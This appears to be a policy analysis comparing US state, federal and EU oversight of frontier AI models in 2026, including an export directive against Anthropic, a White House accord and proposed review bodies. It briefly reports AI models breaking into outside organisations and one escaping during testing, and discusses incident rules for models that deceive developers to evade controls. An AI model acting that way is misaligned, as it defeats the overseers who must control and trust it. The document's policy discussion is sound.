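Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. The EU and some American states choose which developers to supervise mainly by how much computing power they use. The US federal government tests models for one dangerous ability, hacking, and relies on developers to volunteer them.

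### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. They must follow the plan, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries are useful because companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell.

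Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, and losing control of a model counts only if this causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 injured nobody, so the law probably did not require developers to report most of those incidents. A nuclear operator might have to report precursors of this kind within hours.

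New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

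Neither California nor New York can stop a model under these laws. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the full set of duties. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has usually complied. The laws are closer to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt quickly, since they produce evidence that somebody else would have to act on. They therefore don't fit any of the four regimes in the first section's table.

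They may also not last. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites as one of the president's achievements a December 2025 order against the "inconsistent and costly" effects of varying state laws. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. A bipartisan draft bill released in June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. If Congress passed it with weaker reporting duties, the federal government would have less evidence to base later rules on.

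### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which the same 10,000 chips would reach in 29 days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any risks that could affect the EU as a whole, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if nobody has found anything dangerous about the model.

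The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

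The EU has therefore combined oversight triggered by hazards with standing duties and powers of inspection, much as the NRC does for reactors. The main difference is that a reactor stays off until the NRC licenses it, while an AI model can go on sale unless the Commission intervenes. This default is reasonable if the company keeps the model's weights on its own computers. If the company publishes them, the Commission can order a withdrawal but can't retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

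The AI Act also provides for supervised trials in "regulatory sandboxes". A developer and a national authority agree on a plan for testing a new AI system for a limited time before it goes on sale. The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a serious danger that the developer can't reduce. Developers who follow the plan in good faith don't risk fines, but they remain liable for any harm they cause. Under separate rules, developers can test some high-risk systems in real conditions for six months, with one possible extension. They normally need the informed consent of the people involved, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

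Sandboxes are controlled experiments, with prior approval of each trial. But they suit products such as hiring programs better than frontier models, and no developer has to use one. A company can offer a new frontier model across Europe on the first day, without the staged releases required there for engineered crops.

### Washington's voluntary review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), this was his administration's first direct involvement in testing such models before deployment.

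Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the trigger is a model's score on a classified test of hacking ability, which agencies must develop. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. A draft that the administration rejected in May would have allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), while some people in the industry wanted 14.

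On paper, the order creates oversight triggered by a hazard, but it requires no response. A developer can refuse to take part, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also covers only one hazard, hacking, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Liu also wants the government to publish the qualifications for trusted partners, because nobody can tell why one power company gets early access and another does not.

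Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published its test, developers could train models on it and the scores would mean less. That doesn't justify hiding the rules of the process. When the administration finished the framework in early August, an official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The NSA also has interests of its own, since it breaks into foreign networks and might want to use a model that is unusually good at hacking.

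### The June dispute over Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those employed by the company. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for all its customers that evening.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed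 the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department did not publish its evidence, so the public heard only Anthropic's side of the technical argument, and Anthropic had the most to lose.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the directive's likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never used one to deny foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States, access to a product that had been under no export controls.

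The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

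Critics could fairly call this licensing without published rules. The letter to Anthropic that ended the dispute read "a license is no longer required" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), which implies that the company had needed one for 18 days. A developer that has watched a rival suddenly lose its best product will probably treat the next government request as an order, even if the framework is voluntary.

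The comparison with licensing is imperfect, though, and in one respect it makes the government look better than it should. This was only one dispute, and the Commerce Department acted under export law rather than through the June review. But Anthropic's weeks of work with government testers before launching Fable 5 did not protect it. A licensed reactor owner knows what it had to prove to get its licence and can contest an order to shut down, whereas Anthropic had no standard to meet and no finding it could check. The department's action looked more like a product recall than a licensing decision, and nobody outside the government could read the rule behind it.

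Defenders of the directive can point to its speed, since months of hearings would have been useless if the jailbreak had been serious. The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down at once, but it has to give its reasons, and the owner can ask for a hearing afterwards. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Just Security warns that the government may be left with only private orders like this one if it remains unwilling to adopt broader safety rules.

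### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed an agreement with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and should make sure the models don't break into outside systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A board committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

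A company that did all this properly would be safer. An internal team that checked whether test machines were really offline, as the accord calls for, might have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed. But the accord does not legally require any of this and gives the government nothing to inspect. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility".

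Unlike the nuclear industry's self-regulation, the accord has no regulator behind it. But the companies agreed that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, which leaves some threat of government action.

| Rules | What triggers a duty | What the state may see | Can the state stop a model? | Closest regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Computing used in training; for most duties, revenue too | Published plans and incident reports; in California, summaries of internal risks | No | None of the four |
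| EU rules for the largest models | Computing used in training | Documents and, on demand, the model | Yes, in the European market | Hazard-triggered oversight, plus standing duties |
| EU sandboxes | The developer's application | The trial | It can suspend the trial | Prior approval of the trial |
| US order of June 2026 | A secret hacking score, if the developer takes part | The model, for up to 30 days | No | Hazard-triggered oversight, but voluntary |
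| Export directive to Anthropic | A danger judged by the Commerce Department | Whatever the company hands over | In effect, yes | Hazard-triggered oversight, then prior approval |
| White House accord | The company's signature | Nothing | No | None of the four |

### Proposals for a permanent reviewer

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI on 14 July, two weeks after the Anthropic dispute ended. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that is funded by the American stockbrokers it oversees and supervised by a government agency. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. They would do so voluntarily at first, but once the process had proved itself, they would have to take part to release a model in the United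 States, which would be close to prior approval.

The White House was soon considering a similar plan, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation but that the effort then stalled. In October Trump instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which includes Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

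Amodei set out a different plan in November. His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with access much like an employee's, and government power to block risky training. It would also limit how fast AI can help build its own successors, by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for that work. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

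#### Independence

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA requires members of the public to outnumber industry representatives on its board, though critics worry that the public members gradually come to share the industry's priorities. The article, whose three co-authors include two former AI officials at the NSA and the government's standards institute, proposes using the companies' money only for shared testing equipment and funding the work of defining "safe" entirely from other sources.

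The comparison with rating agencies is a little unfair. Those agencies rated their clients leniently partly because a client could switch to a competitor. The NRC gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but they can't choose another regulator or refuse to pay. A single AI body with compulsory fees would be in a similar position. But during Hassabis's voluntary phase, a company that disliked the results could leave, so the body would be weakest in its first years, when it was trying to establish its standards.

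#### Access and expertise

Outside evaluators currently see what a company chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see far more, including what happens during training. They resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, except that nobody can ask those inspectors to leave. Until Congress passes a law, Anthropic decides what its evaluators may examine and publish, and it has already redacted much of METR's evidence. Access required by law would be better than either company's voluntary access.

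Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Experts in testing frontier models increasingly work for private companies, which can pay far more than a government. A similar shortage helped delay the breakup of the AEC. An industry-funded body could offer competitive salaries, but many of its staff would come from the companies they tested and might hope to return. Liu's research centres avoid some of this conflict of interest because their contracts restrict outside work.

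The same tests also produce secrets, and a body with early access to every company's best model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. If the government classified all its findings to protect them, the public would learn little, and allies in Brussels or Tokyo would have no particular reason to trust an American verdict. A sensible compromise would be to publish the methods and conclusions but withhold the details of an attack, though outsiders still couldn't check the hardest cases.

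#### Power to act

The body Hassabis proposes would act just before a model's release. That is too late if someone steals the model from storage or it breaks out during testing, as one did in 2026. Amodei's plan would allow earlier action, because the government could block dangerous training and evaluators would be present during training.

The proposed wait would delay a company's research by less than the length of the wait, because the company could keep using its old model. Suppose the old model already doubles the speed of research and a new one would triple it. During a 90-day wait, the company completes the equivalent of 180 days of research without AI, instead of 270. The new model can then make up the missing 90 days' worth in 30 days, which is the total delay. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the same wait delays the company by 72 days. The rule therefore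 slows a company most when its models improve most abruptly, which is when evaluators most need the time.

A wait in one country could also help developers in another. Amodei wants coordination with China as well as continued limits on its access to advanced chips, and he has praised the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far less than an agreement to slow down, but a government that learned within hours that another country's model had escaped might be able to protect its own networks.

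### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks uses it for a related complaint, that leading companies ask for expensive rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to licences.

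Careful thresholds partly address the concern that regulation favours large companies. California's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so a start-up doesn't have to write a catastrophe plan. A company's motives for supporting a rule are also weak evidence of whether the rule is good. An airline might favour strict maintenance rules because they hurt its cheaper competitors, but passengers would still want somebody to inspect the engines.

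The 90-day wait would slow down different companies depending on how the law defined a "much stronger" model. If the law compared each model with the best one on the market, the leading company would have to wait while its rivals caught up, so the leader would be asking for a rule against itself. If the law compared each model with the same developer's previous one, a smaller company that made a large jump would have to wait even if it had only drawn level with the leader. The second definition would help protect Anthropic's position, but Congress could rule it out with one sentence in the law.

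Secret rules may make regulatory capture more likely than strict rules do. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, including the progressive Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework for the voluntary review. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. People can test Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan against a published text, but nobody outside the process could test whether the government's own framework favours the companies that have seen it.

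### A dangerous finding before release

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue finishes training a model in March 2027, using 3 × 10^26 operations. In April its testers find that the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The company plans to release it in Europe and the United States in June.

The European Commission would already know about the model, because the model's training had passed the EU's threshold. The company would have to assess and reduce the biological risk before selling the model in Europe. If it had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, it would also have to give the Commission a detailed safety report by release. The Commission could then demand access to the model, run its own tests and keep the model off the European market.

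In the United States, the company might not have to tell anyone in April. The finding would not be a critical safety incident in California or New York, because nobody had been harmed and the model had not deceived its developer. The company would have to follow its own published plan, which might contain an if-then commitment to add safeguards. If it used the model internally, the danger should appear in its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, perhaps three months later. The NSA's test would not cover the finding, because it measures hacking. Under the accord, the company's auditor and board committee should learn of the danger and see that the company deals with it, but neither has to tell the government.

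The Commerce Department could send the company a letter like the one Anthropic received, but only if it heard about the model. The legal case would probably be stronger, since the export law concerns weapons of mass destruction and this model could help someone make one. But the letter might not stop Americans from using the model.

In June the company would publish a report for California summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks, and it could release the model in the United States the same day. If the release broke the company's own plan, the attorney general could seek a fine afterwards.

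If the testers had instead found that the model was good at hacking, the company could have offered it to the government in May for up to 30 days. The company could also have declined to do so, but it would have risked receiving another unexpected letter.

The body Hassabis proposes would test for the biological danger in May, and once participation became compulsory, the company could not release the model in the United States without that review. Under Amodei's plan, an embedded evaluator could learn of the result in April, on the same day as the company's managers. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it.

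For now, an American official would most likely hear about the virus in April from an employee. California's law protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.
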